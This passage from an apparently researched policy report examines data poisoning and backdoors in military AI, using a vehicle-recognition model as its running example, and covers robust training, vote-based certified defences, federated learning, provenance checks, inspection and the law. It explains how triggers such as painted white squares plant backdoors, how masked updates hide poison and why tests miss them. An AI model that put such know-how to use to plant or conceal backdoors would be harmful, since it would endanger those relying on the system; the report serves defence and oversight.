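where the w's are the model's weights. Every bit of weight therefore has a fixed price, and training drops any clue too weak to be worth it. The result is a map with fewer highlighted pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with two layers. Their proof describes what happens as the amount of data and the size of the network grow without limit and the permitted change shrinks to zero, so it explains the pattern without guaranteeing it for a deep network like the vehicle model.

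*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) provides the best recent measurements, comparing the same network designs with and without robust training.

| | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% |
| ImageNette (larger photographs), clean accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% |
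| ImageNette, accuracy under attack | 1.6% | 12.2% |

Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated how well saliency maps explained the models' decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the maps 2.08 for the ordinary models and 2.99 for the robust ones, and their trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08. On CIFAR-10, the robust models' maps also better identified the pixels that drove the decision, which suggests they were more accurate as well as neater.

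Robust training made the maps worse on one measure, stability. The maps sometimes changed noticeably when the model's output hardly did, so two almost identical photographs could receive different explanations. Some students described these maps as sharp but incomplete. Blurring the network's internal signals slightly during robust training made the maps more stable and raised the ratings a little further. The students did not have to spot wrong labels, so the study doesn't show that clearer maps would help an analyst catch a mistake.

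Other results also link robustness to readable explanations. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found recognisable gradients in models hardened by a different method, which adds random noise to the input. The link also works in the other direction. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained models to have gradients that make sense to people, and the models became harder to fool. In *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, Pan and Zhang (2021) built networks layer by layer, keeping only units that a person could match to a concept, and report that these networks also resisted evasion better.

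*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) explains that a gradient also shows an attacker which pixels to change. In a robust model, though, small changes to those pixels have less effect, so the attacker gains less from the gradient.

Robust training may make a network's inner workings easier to follow, but this is less certain. Networks are hard to read partly because they use the same units for several concepts, which researchers call superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this sharing is a major cause of evasion, and reports that robust training reduced it in both toy and real models. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes the reduction in toy models to robust networks representing fewer features, so fewer have to share units. It leaves open whether real networks become noticeably easier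 to interpret. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), however, reports that networks with a simple task and plenty of capacity responded to robust training by representing more features.

The evidence on gradients is still strong enough to reject the general claim that protecting a model makes it more opaque. The main drawback of robust training is lower accuracy. Among the models Fenaux and colleagues tested, the 12 undefended ones averaged 94.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and the 66 defended ones averaged 87.7%. The models varied in design, so the 6.3-point difference does not isolate the effect of hardening. Bhusal and colleagues measured that effect for their own designs and settings, and found a drop of 10.4 points on the same pictures.

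### Hardening against evasion can help a poisoner

Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that models trained to ignore small changes to their input were less likely to ignore a small trigger. They added a small patch, the trigger, to 5% of the training pictures, all from the class the attacker wanted the model to choose, and left the labels correct. They then trained networks on these pictures with and without robust training.

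| Pictures | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues' explanation follows from the turret example. Robust training teaches a network to ignore faint clues and rely on strong ones, and a distinct patch that always appears with the same label is a very strong clue. The NeurIPS (2020) review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* suggested presenting the result more narrowly, as evidence that robust networks rely on different features and therefore pick up this kind of trigger more readily, rather than as a general trade-off between two kinds of security.

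Later work supports the narrower reading. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the outcome depends on the type and size of the changes the model learns to resist. When training allowed each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture to move by up to 12 steps out of 255, a patch trigger still worked every time. At 16 steps it almost never worked, but accuracy on clean pictures fell to about 70%. Training on pictures whose pixels had shifted position worked much better against patches. It cut the attack's success rate to 3%, probably by distorting the patch, and clean accuracy was 84%. Training on colour changes could also stop a trigger made of a faint image spread across the whole picture, but training on shifted pixels did little against it.

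Gao and colleagues then combined the two kinds of training. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and average accuracy on clean data fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. The method needs no clean reference data and no knowledge of the trigger, so it would suit a force that distrusts the data it has collected.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports another favourable case, in which a backdoor succeeded 0% to 5% of the time after robust training and every time after ordinary training. As the amount of poison grew, the robust model's error on slightly altered training pictures also rose from 9% to 41%, so a developer who tracked this error might notice that something was wrong.

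An air force that hardens its vehicle model against evasion can't assume that it has also made poisoning harder. If someone has already put white squares into the training photographs to plant a backdoor, the usual form of robust training may make that backdoor more reliable.

### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence with a proof. The developer divides the training data into k separate parts and trains one model on each. To label a new photograph, all k models vote and the most common label is chosen. A fixed formula assigns each training sample to a part based only on its own content, so adding one sample cannot move any of the others.

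Suppose 50 vehicle models look at a photograph, and 35 vote "tank" and 15 vote "truck". A sample that an attacker adds goes into one part and reaches one model. At worst, it turns one "tank" vote into a "truck" vote. After m additions, the worst possible result is

35 − m votes for "tank" against 15 + m for "truck"

"Tank" still wins if 35 − m is greater than 15 + m, so m must be less than 10. Nine added samples leave "tank" with at least 26 votes against at most 24, so they cannot change the result, but ten could produce a tie. In general, the result is safe against any number of additions smaller than half the winner's lead.

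Removing a sample counts as one change, the same as adding one. Altering a sample counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part and affect a second model. The same 35 to 15 vote is therefore safe against only four altered photographs. The proof holds whatever the poison looks like, and nobody has to detect the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the proof requires only a limit on how many models each sample can affect.

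The guarantees weaken as the task gets harder. Levine and Feizi calculated how many images an attacker could add to the training data with no effect on the results for at least half of the test pictures. The limit was more than 500 for handwritten digits, but only 20 for traffic signs and nine for CIFAR-10, or less than 0.02% of its 50,000 training pictures. When the attacker could change only labels, a variant of the method tolerated more than 300 false labels on CIFAR-10. A real attack might need far more poison than these guaranteed minimums. But a limit of nine does not prove a model safe for a force that fears a few hundred poisoned photographs.

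The method is harder to use with military data because each model trains on only a small share of the collection. If TNO divided its 1,456 vehicle images among 50 models, each would learn from about 29. A force could make up for the shortage by starting every model from the same public network, but a backdoor in that network could then affect all 50 votes, and the proof would not cover it. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the winning label is correct, since 50 unpoisoned models can all mistake the same bus for a tank.

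Later methods extend the idea. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each part of the data to several models to get stronger guarantees. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine random selection of the data with added noise. Their guarantees can account for how many training examples an attacker corrupts, how much each one changes, and whether the attacker also alters the input later, for example by adding a trigger.

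Voting makes a decision harder to explain. An analyst can examine one saliency map for a single model but has 50 to examine for 50 models, and the 35 models that voted "tank" may have had different reasons. Perhaps 20 responded to the turret and 15 to the sand. Averaging the maps would colour both areas, which would describe none of the models correctly and hide that 15 of the 35 "tank" votes rested on sand. Research into a network's inner workings also gets harder, since the same concept will usually involve different units in each network.

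Analysts understand less about why the system chose a label than they would with a single model, but the vote is easy to understand and shows more about how far the label depends on the training data. A narrow majority means that a small change in the data might have changed the answer. Analysts can also trace each vote to a known part of the data. If three of the fifty models keep calling a particular kind of tank a truck, inspectors can start by searching the three-fiftieths of the collection used to train them.

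### When allies train a model together

Allies may want to train a shared vehicle model without showing one another their photographs. In federated learning, each country trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a coordinator only the resulting parameter changes, called an update. The coordinator averages the updates and sends out the improved model, and the process repeats. A disloyal contractor in any of the countries can poison the shared model by sending a false update.

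Keeping the photographs local does not fully protect them. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have reconstructed private data from the gradients that machines exchange in such training. Secure aggregation, which Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in a practical form in 2017, addresses this by giving the coordinator the total of the updates without access to any individual update.

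Suppose the updates of three allies are the single numbers 4, 6 and 5. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one of the two adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the first and second allies agree on 20, the first and third on 7, and the second and third on 11, they send:

| Ally | True update | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 + 20 + 7 = 31 |
| Second | 6 | 6 − 20 + 11 = −3 |
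| Third | 5 | 5 − 7 − 11 = −13 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the coordinator gets the correct total of 15 and an average of 5. Each message on its own contains no useful information. Real systems do this for every parameter and still work if a partner drops out midway.

If someone at the third ally replaces its 5 with 50, the message becomes 32 and the average rises to 20. The coordinator can see that the average is unusual, but 32 looks no more suspicious than 31. Without the masking, the coordinator could have compared the three updates and discarded the 50, or used the middle value instead of the average. Secure aggregation rules out both remedies because they require the individual updates, which it is designed to hide. Of all the measures discussed here, it is the clearest example of a protection that obstructs inspection, although it protects the allies' data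 and not the model's integrity.

One of several proposed compromises uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets an ally prove a fact about its update without revealing the update. RoFL, a research system from 2021, uses them to enforce a limit on the size of each update. With a limit of 10, the coordinator would reject the 50, and the third ally could raise the average to 6.7 at most. A patient attacker could still push the model a little in every round, and an update that plants a backdoor doesn't have to be large.

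Another compromise is to add up the updates in small groups and compare the totals. The coordinator can then trace a fault to a group, but smaller groups hide less about each member. The allies can also test every new version of the shared model on their own photographs. This would reveal general damage, but probably not a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

Even a coordinator who could see every update might struggle to tell which were poisoned. A country that trains on vehicles in snow will send different updates from one that trains in the desert, even if both are honest. Discarding unusual updates would remove some poison but also lose the data that make an alliance's model better than a national one.

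### Provenance, signing and access control

The measures governments most often recommend leave the model unchanged. In May 2025 the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It names three main risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the world gradually stops resembling the training data. It advises organisations to track where their data came from, check that files have not changed in storage or transit, have trusted people digitally sign each revision, restrict access to the data and encrypt it. It also advises those building on someone else's model to ask the supplier for assurances about the training data.

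These checks compare only files and signatures, so they work the same way whether or not anyone understands the model. A computer checks each photograph against a stored digital fingerprint, as in the web image collections described earlier, and a signature on the fingerprint shows who approved that version. The air force can also sign the finished model, which lets a ground crew confirm that the model on the aircraft is the one that inspectors tested.

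Provenance records also make later repairs easier. If counter-intelligence officers discover that one of the contractor's labellers worked for the enemy, a good record will list every photograph that person handled. The air force can remove those photographs and retrain without having to work out what the labeller was trying to achieve. Without the record, it would have to distrust the whole collection.

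But these checks miss any poison that was already in a file when someone signed it. A labeller with a valid account can sign false labels. Footage of the enemy trucks with a painted symbol would also pass, because the drone really filmed them and its flight record is genuine. Text from the open web often has no reliable history to record.

Hershkovitz argues that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning, and recommends requiring provenance and integrity controls while datasets and models are being made, not just when a force deploys them. In this view, the aim is to know where data came from, how far to trust them, and what to do when that trust fails. That aim is more realistic than proving a dataset clean, but it depends on suppliers keeping records that a buyer cannot reconstruct afterwards.

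Provenance records make the data more transparent, so the air force has to decide who may see them. A complete history of the vehicle photographs, for example, would show which drones flew where. An inspector needs that information to judge the data, but the enemy could use it to choose what to show the sensors next.

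## What must armed forces be able to explain, and to whom?

Test results, parameters and lists of known faults can help an enemy as well as an inspector, just as provenance records can. An air force therefore has to work out which facts each group of people needs for its work and what would happen if those facts leaked.

### Eight audiences

*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a force's own staff understand a system, from external transparency towards other states and the public. Armed forces accept internal transparency far more readily. One reason for caution about external transparency is that revealing how a system works could show an enemy how to poison its data. Each kind serves people with very different needs.

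| Audience | What they need to know | What disclosure to them risks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which data and parameters cause an error | An insider could poison the data or sell the model |
| Tester | The parameters, the training data and the intended use | A leak would show the enemy which faults the tests miss |
| Legal reviewer | How the system behaves in its intended conditions, and how often it fails | Any limits on its use amount to a list of its weaknesses |
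| Commander | Those limits, and what the tests left out | Captured orders could reveal the limits |
| Operator | Signs of a wrong output, and how to override it | The enemy may capture the device or its manual |
| Ally | Whether the system is safe near its own troops, and who supplied it | The secret is only as safe as the ally's networks |
| Court | What the system received and produced in one incident, and what people did next | Secret evidence may become public |
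| Public | What the force uses AI for, under which rules and with what failures | Details may reveal where the data come from |

Only the developer and the tester have much use for the inside of the model. Marijan asks whether a commander needs to understand how every node of a system connects. For the vehicle model, a commander surely does not, because nobody can plan tomorrow's mission from a printout of parameters. A commander can use the knowledge that the testers never tried the model in snow and that it mistakes one bus in fifty for a tank. It also helps to know which contractor labelled the photographs, so that the commander can stop using the model as soon as that contractor comes under suspicion.

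A court or a military investigator needs a good record of one event. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that opacity can hamper investigations into alleged violations of the law of war. Suppose a crew attacks a bus that the model labelled "tank". Investigators who have the original image and the exact version of the model can paint out one part of the image at a time and rerun the model to see whether the label changes. If the label changes only when they paint out a small white square, they have good evidence of a backdoor or a natural flaw, and the crew may not be to blame. Without the record, they probably could not tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that growing complexity will make foreign interference hard to distinguish from system failure.

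An audit can tell the public a good deal about military AI without showing them a model or helping anyone poison one. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six of the ten had identified risks in operational use. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

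The Pentagon has been less open about its targeting doctrine. It revised the doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the revision, although it is unclassified. The latest public edition dates from 2018. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter in the revision that anticipates systems in which AI initiates an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

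### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Operative words | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | States must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" | States that have joined the protocol, which the United States has not |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 51(4) | "Indiscriminate attacks are prohibited" | Those states by treaty, and others through customary law |
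| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The Pentagon and its staff |
| NATO's principle of explainability and traceability | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Nobody in law; it is a political commitment by the allies |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No agreed rule yet | Nobody |

Neither of these articles of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war, mentions explanation. Article 36 requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to check whether using it would break international law. The state does this check itself and does not have to publish the result. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

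It is unclear how far Article 36 applies to software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software leading to a strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a poisoned recommendation model would need a weapon review even if a human fires the weapon.

Reviewers may also have little time. A Pentagon memorandum on anti-drone weapons, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, calls for legal reviews to be finished generally within ten days after the reviewer has the necessary information. Ten days may be enough to read a test report, but hardly enough to commission a missing study of the training data. Under the memorandum, the services also must not repeat a safety review of the same system unless a material change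 creates a new risk. Retraining a model ought to count as such a change, because one new batch of data can introduce a backdoor.

Article 51(4) covers, among other things, attacks with weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military target. A backdoored weapon nearly fits this description whenever the enemy shows it the trigger. But the law generally judges commanders on what they could reasonably have known, so a commander who had no reason to suspect the model would probably not be at fault.

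The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is more specific. It requires enough testing to give confidence that weapons will work against opponents who adapt, and it calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. These requirements could cover poisoning, but the directive does not say how deep an audit must go. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through its review process, so outsiders cannot easily judge how the directive works in practice.

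On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public. The memorandum calls for military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but does not list explainability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it, which a force can do to some extent without understanding the system. An update that followed this wording closely could drop the 2023 demand for explanation.

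Worried about the short deadline, US Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after a serious incident, which gives adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. A poisoner with that aim might only need to make a weapon attack friendly troops or a host country's civilians once, and would not need to disable it.

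NATO adopted its explainability principle in 2021 as one of six for the responsible use of AI. Because the principle includes the word "appropriately", each ally can decide who needs to understand what. Kunertova recommends that NATO make its sensitive AI a black box to adversaries without weakening accountability inside the alliance. These aims are compatible in theory, but NATO has 32 members, and each additional country that can examine a model is another place from which its details could leak.

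The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. News.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* reports that in September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that on 21 November a review conference gave the group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a treaty. Until the parties agree on new rules, existing law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others.

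### Is a good prediction enough?

The treaties do not mention explanation, so lawyers and researchers disagree about whether a force needs one. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, separates two demands on military AI. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if it does so for reasons they can follow.

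A force can predict a system's behaviour without understanding how it works, or the reverse. After enough tests, it may be able to predict that the vehicle model will recognise nearly every tank in the desert without knowing which features the model uses. Engineers may understand every rule in a drone's navigation program and still not know what the drone will do in a tunnel that nobody has mapped. The tunnel example comes from Holland Michel. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) replies that nobody knows exactly what a soldier will do in the tunnel either, and that what matters is whether people can predict the response to a given situation.

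How predictable a backdoored model is depends on who is predicting. The air force can predict its labels for ordinary photographs, but the attacker can also predict its labels when the white square appears. The air force might close this gap by finding out why the model gives the labels it does.

The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for both qualities. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Anews reports that after the November conference the Committee again urged states to prohibit unpredictable ones. The 2021 wording concerns a weapon's effects, so a force might satisfy it by explaining well what the weapon will strike and when, without describing the network inside. A poisoned weapon would fail this standard, but its owner would not know and could field it in good faith. The ban would be much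 more useful against poisoning if it came with a duty to check where the model and its data came from.

In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks whether test results can replace an explanation. The danger is that a system may reach the right answers for the wrong reasons, then later apply the same logic with disastrous results. Boothby concedes that humans also make mistakes, but people can usually identify those mistakes and learn from them, which may be impossible with an opaque system.

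Boothby leaves most of the piece's ten questions open but expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree. States would set the level of trust required for each use, and testers would check whether a system meets it. A system that helps decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, for example, might need a ten on a scale of zero to ten.

Poisoning makes such a measurement misleading. Suppose tests show that the vehicle model misses 0.1% of tanks, well within the threshold. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that someone planted a backdoor that always works, and that the enemy would paint the trigger on every tank in a war. The chance of missing a given tank is then

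0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

or eleven times the tested rate. The errors would also come together. Ordinary mistakes are scattered over many missions, while the backdoor would make the model miss every tank in the same battle. No accuracy test measures the 1%, which depends on who handled the data and how closely anyone watched them. A threshold for trust would have to include that judgement as well as the test score.

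Boothby also wants testers to have a complete list of what can make a system go wrong, including enemy hacking, and to test for all of it. He wants them to check that the system reliably warns its operator whenever it is not working as designed. The list can never be complete for backdoors, because testers cannot try every possible trigger. The warning would probably fail too, because a poisoned model that responds to its trigger is working as it was trained to.

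Another gap in the usual procedure is that a legal reviewer considers only the circumstances in which the force intends to use a weapon. The reviewer could decide that these do not include encountering a tank with a white square on its roof. For a model that watches the enemy, it would be safer to treat anything the enemy can paint, park or transmit as part of normal use. Commanders would also rely on the reviewer's mistake, because they are entitled to assume that the systems their state issues to them comply with the law.

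Wood doubts that explanations help the people who use weapons. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. If a human oversees it, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a full one takes too long to read in combat. Wood cites an image model that produced almost identical heat maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one picture of a dog. A plausible explanation might also convince a force that anyone with general training can handle any system.

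Wood would rather pair each system with a handler who trains with it for a long time, as the army does with combat dogs. A handler cannot read a dog's mind but knows when it is likely to misbehave, often better than an animal psychologist would. In this view, explanations are mainly useful to the engineers who design a system or investigate its faults.

The dog analogy holds for accidents but not for sabotage. A handler learns from experience, but could work with a backdoored model for years and learn nothing about the backdoor if its trigger never appeared. An enemy cannot train a dog to obey a secret command without the dog ever showing a sign of it beforehand. Wood also assumes that everyone who develops or deploys the weapon is trying to act in good faith, which excludes dishonest suppliers.

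The rest of Wood's argument is stronger. Looking for poison is a job for engineers before deployment and after an incident, which is when Wood thinks explanations are valuable. Wood's warning against treating an explanation as a formality applies even more to a poisoned model, because someone may have falsified its explanations.

Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who both work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, take the opposite side in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*. They argue that a force needs to know what happens inside a system to use it safely and lawfully. They also object that companies present prototypes as finished products, and that buyers who cannot look inside have trouble telling the difference. They admit that the technical problem is unsolved. Even for models that detect objects, explanations depend heavily on the design, the training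 data and the setting, and often get worse when the data change.

That admission weakens their case a little, because an air force that can inspect the vehicle model may still not understand it. But access is useful even without a full explanation. With the files, inspectors can run backdoor scanners, look for odd groups in the training data and check who supplied each photograph. For defending against poisoning, these checks are a better reason to demand access than explanation is. Wood and the two Dutch researchers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Wood writes mostly about the soldier in the field and the Dutch researchers write mostly about the buyer.

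### What a supplier can hide or change

Lindelauf and Meerveld describe two ways companies keep military AI opaque. Some with the means to build advanced systems do not bother to make them explainable. Others make theirs explainable but keep their methods secret for fear of losing a competitive advantage. Burrell's distinction between secrecy and true opacity applies here, because a contract can remove the secrecy but not the opacity.

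What a force can inspect depends on what the supplier delivers. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers and the force only sends queries, the force can test the outputs but cannot scan the parameters, and it may not know whether the model is still the version it tested last month. If the force has the parameters on its own machines, it can freeze that version and examine it. It still cannot trace a fault to the training data, which suppliers of leading language models rarely hand over and which would be too large for anyone to read.

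New Pentagon software rules, in force since 8 September 2026, address part of this. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI to write software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test it. Suppliers of approved AI services must let designated authorities audit and monitor how people use those services. If a model later turns out to have a backdoor, investigators could use the records to find which programs were written with it. But the rules as reported concern the use of a model, so an auditor who can read every query still learns nothing about the data the supplier used to train it.

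A supplier can also restrict what its customer does with a model, and in 2026 such restrictions led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

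The Pentagon held that the law sets the limits on how it uses a model, while Anthropic held that a supplier may set narrower ones. A supplier's power to alter a model is a separate issue, since a company could permit every use in its contract and still change the model without telling anyone. NSPM-11 covers both issues. It requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system on which its forces depend, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's commentary *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at suppliers that want to limit how the government uses their products.

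The rule against unapproved changes helps inspectors, because a report on one version of a model is of little use for judging the next. But a supplier that finds a fault may have to wait for approval before repairing it. The memorandum calls for its aim to be achieved "through contractual clauses or other means". Clauses are the weaker option, because a supplier willing to plant a backdoor, which can degrade a system without the owner's knowledge, would also be willing to sign a promise that it had not. Running the model on government machines prevents remote changes but does not remove any backdoor already in the parameters.

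Restrictions added in good faith can complicate the search for backdoors. If a supplier trains its model to refuse certain requests but does not list them all, a refusal triggered only by particular words can look much like a backdoor to an inspector. A supplier that wants to keep such restrictions should therefore declare them before the inspection, so that anything else the inspectors find needs an explanation.

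NSPM-11 may also make each inspection matter more. It directs agencies to adopt commercial and open-source models quickly, from several suppliers, and to set up exchanges for sharing data and models. Having several suppliers prevents any single company from cutting off the armed forces, but it also increases the number of models to inspect. Sharing lets one careful inspection serve many agencies, but it could also spread one poisoned model or dataset to all of them.

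### Inspection without publication

Lindelauf and Meerveld propose that suppliers keep their systems closed to the general market but open them to trusted government partners, who could audit them under strict contracts. NSPM-11 contains parts of this arrangement. It directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and other bodies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint exercises to attack models and help with vetting staff. It also calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security by early October 2026.

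In an inspection of this kind, the vehicle model's contractor could bring the parameters, training photographs, labelling records and training program to a secure government site. Cleared inspectors would take a digital fingerprint of the model, scan it and examine the data with methods the contractor does not know in advance. They could also retrain the model with their own random numbers, which would remove any backdoor the contractor had hidden in the original ones. The commander would then receive the fingerprint, the limits on use and a verdict, while the legal reviewer would see the evidence behind them. No information about the photographs or the scanners would have to leave the site.

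The shortage of inspectors is probably the weakest point. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon's division for responsible AI, which teaches its guidelines, had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026. The department is unlikely to fill the rest. Inspecting models takes rarer skills than teaching guidelines, and the companies that build the models compete for the same people. Lindelauf and Meerveld warn that a force without enough expertise of its own gains little from even the best partnership.

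Cleared inspectors are also a security risk. Someone who knows the data, the scanners and the faults found could tell an enemy how to poison the next model. A force can divide the work, so that the people who examine the photographs do not know which scanners their colleagues run on the model's parameters. This limits what any one inspector could reveal, but makes it harder to connect a strange result in the model with a strange photograph in the data.

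A government inspector may not be independent enough. If the air force has announced a new system and promised it to its pilots, inspectors on its own staff will feel pressure to approve it. An inspector who reports to another ministry or to parliament would feel less pressure. Marijan thinks that a reputable third party should ideally evaluate such systems, but that outside audits are unlikely because states guard military AI closely.

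An armed force that downloads a public model has no contract with the people who trained it and no right to their data. If the developer is in a rival country, the force has no prospect of getting either. Even if the data were available, retraining a large language model from scratch to check the developer's account would cost far more than retraining the vehicle model.

Finally, closed inspection does little for outsiders. Marijan points out that some states have told one another roughly how many nuclear warheads they hold, and thinks sharing information about tests could build confidence in military AI. Outsiders can understand a warhead count, but it is almost impossible for them to check a statement that inspectors with security clearance found no backdoor. A state could say more about its procedure, such as who inspects, how often and what happens to a model that fails, while keeping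 the names of its scanners secret.
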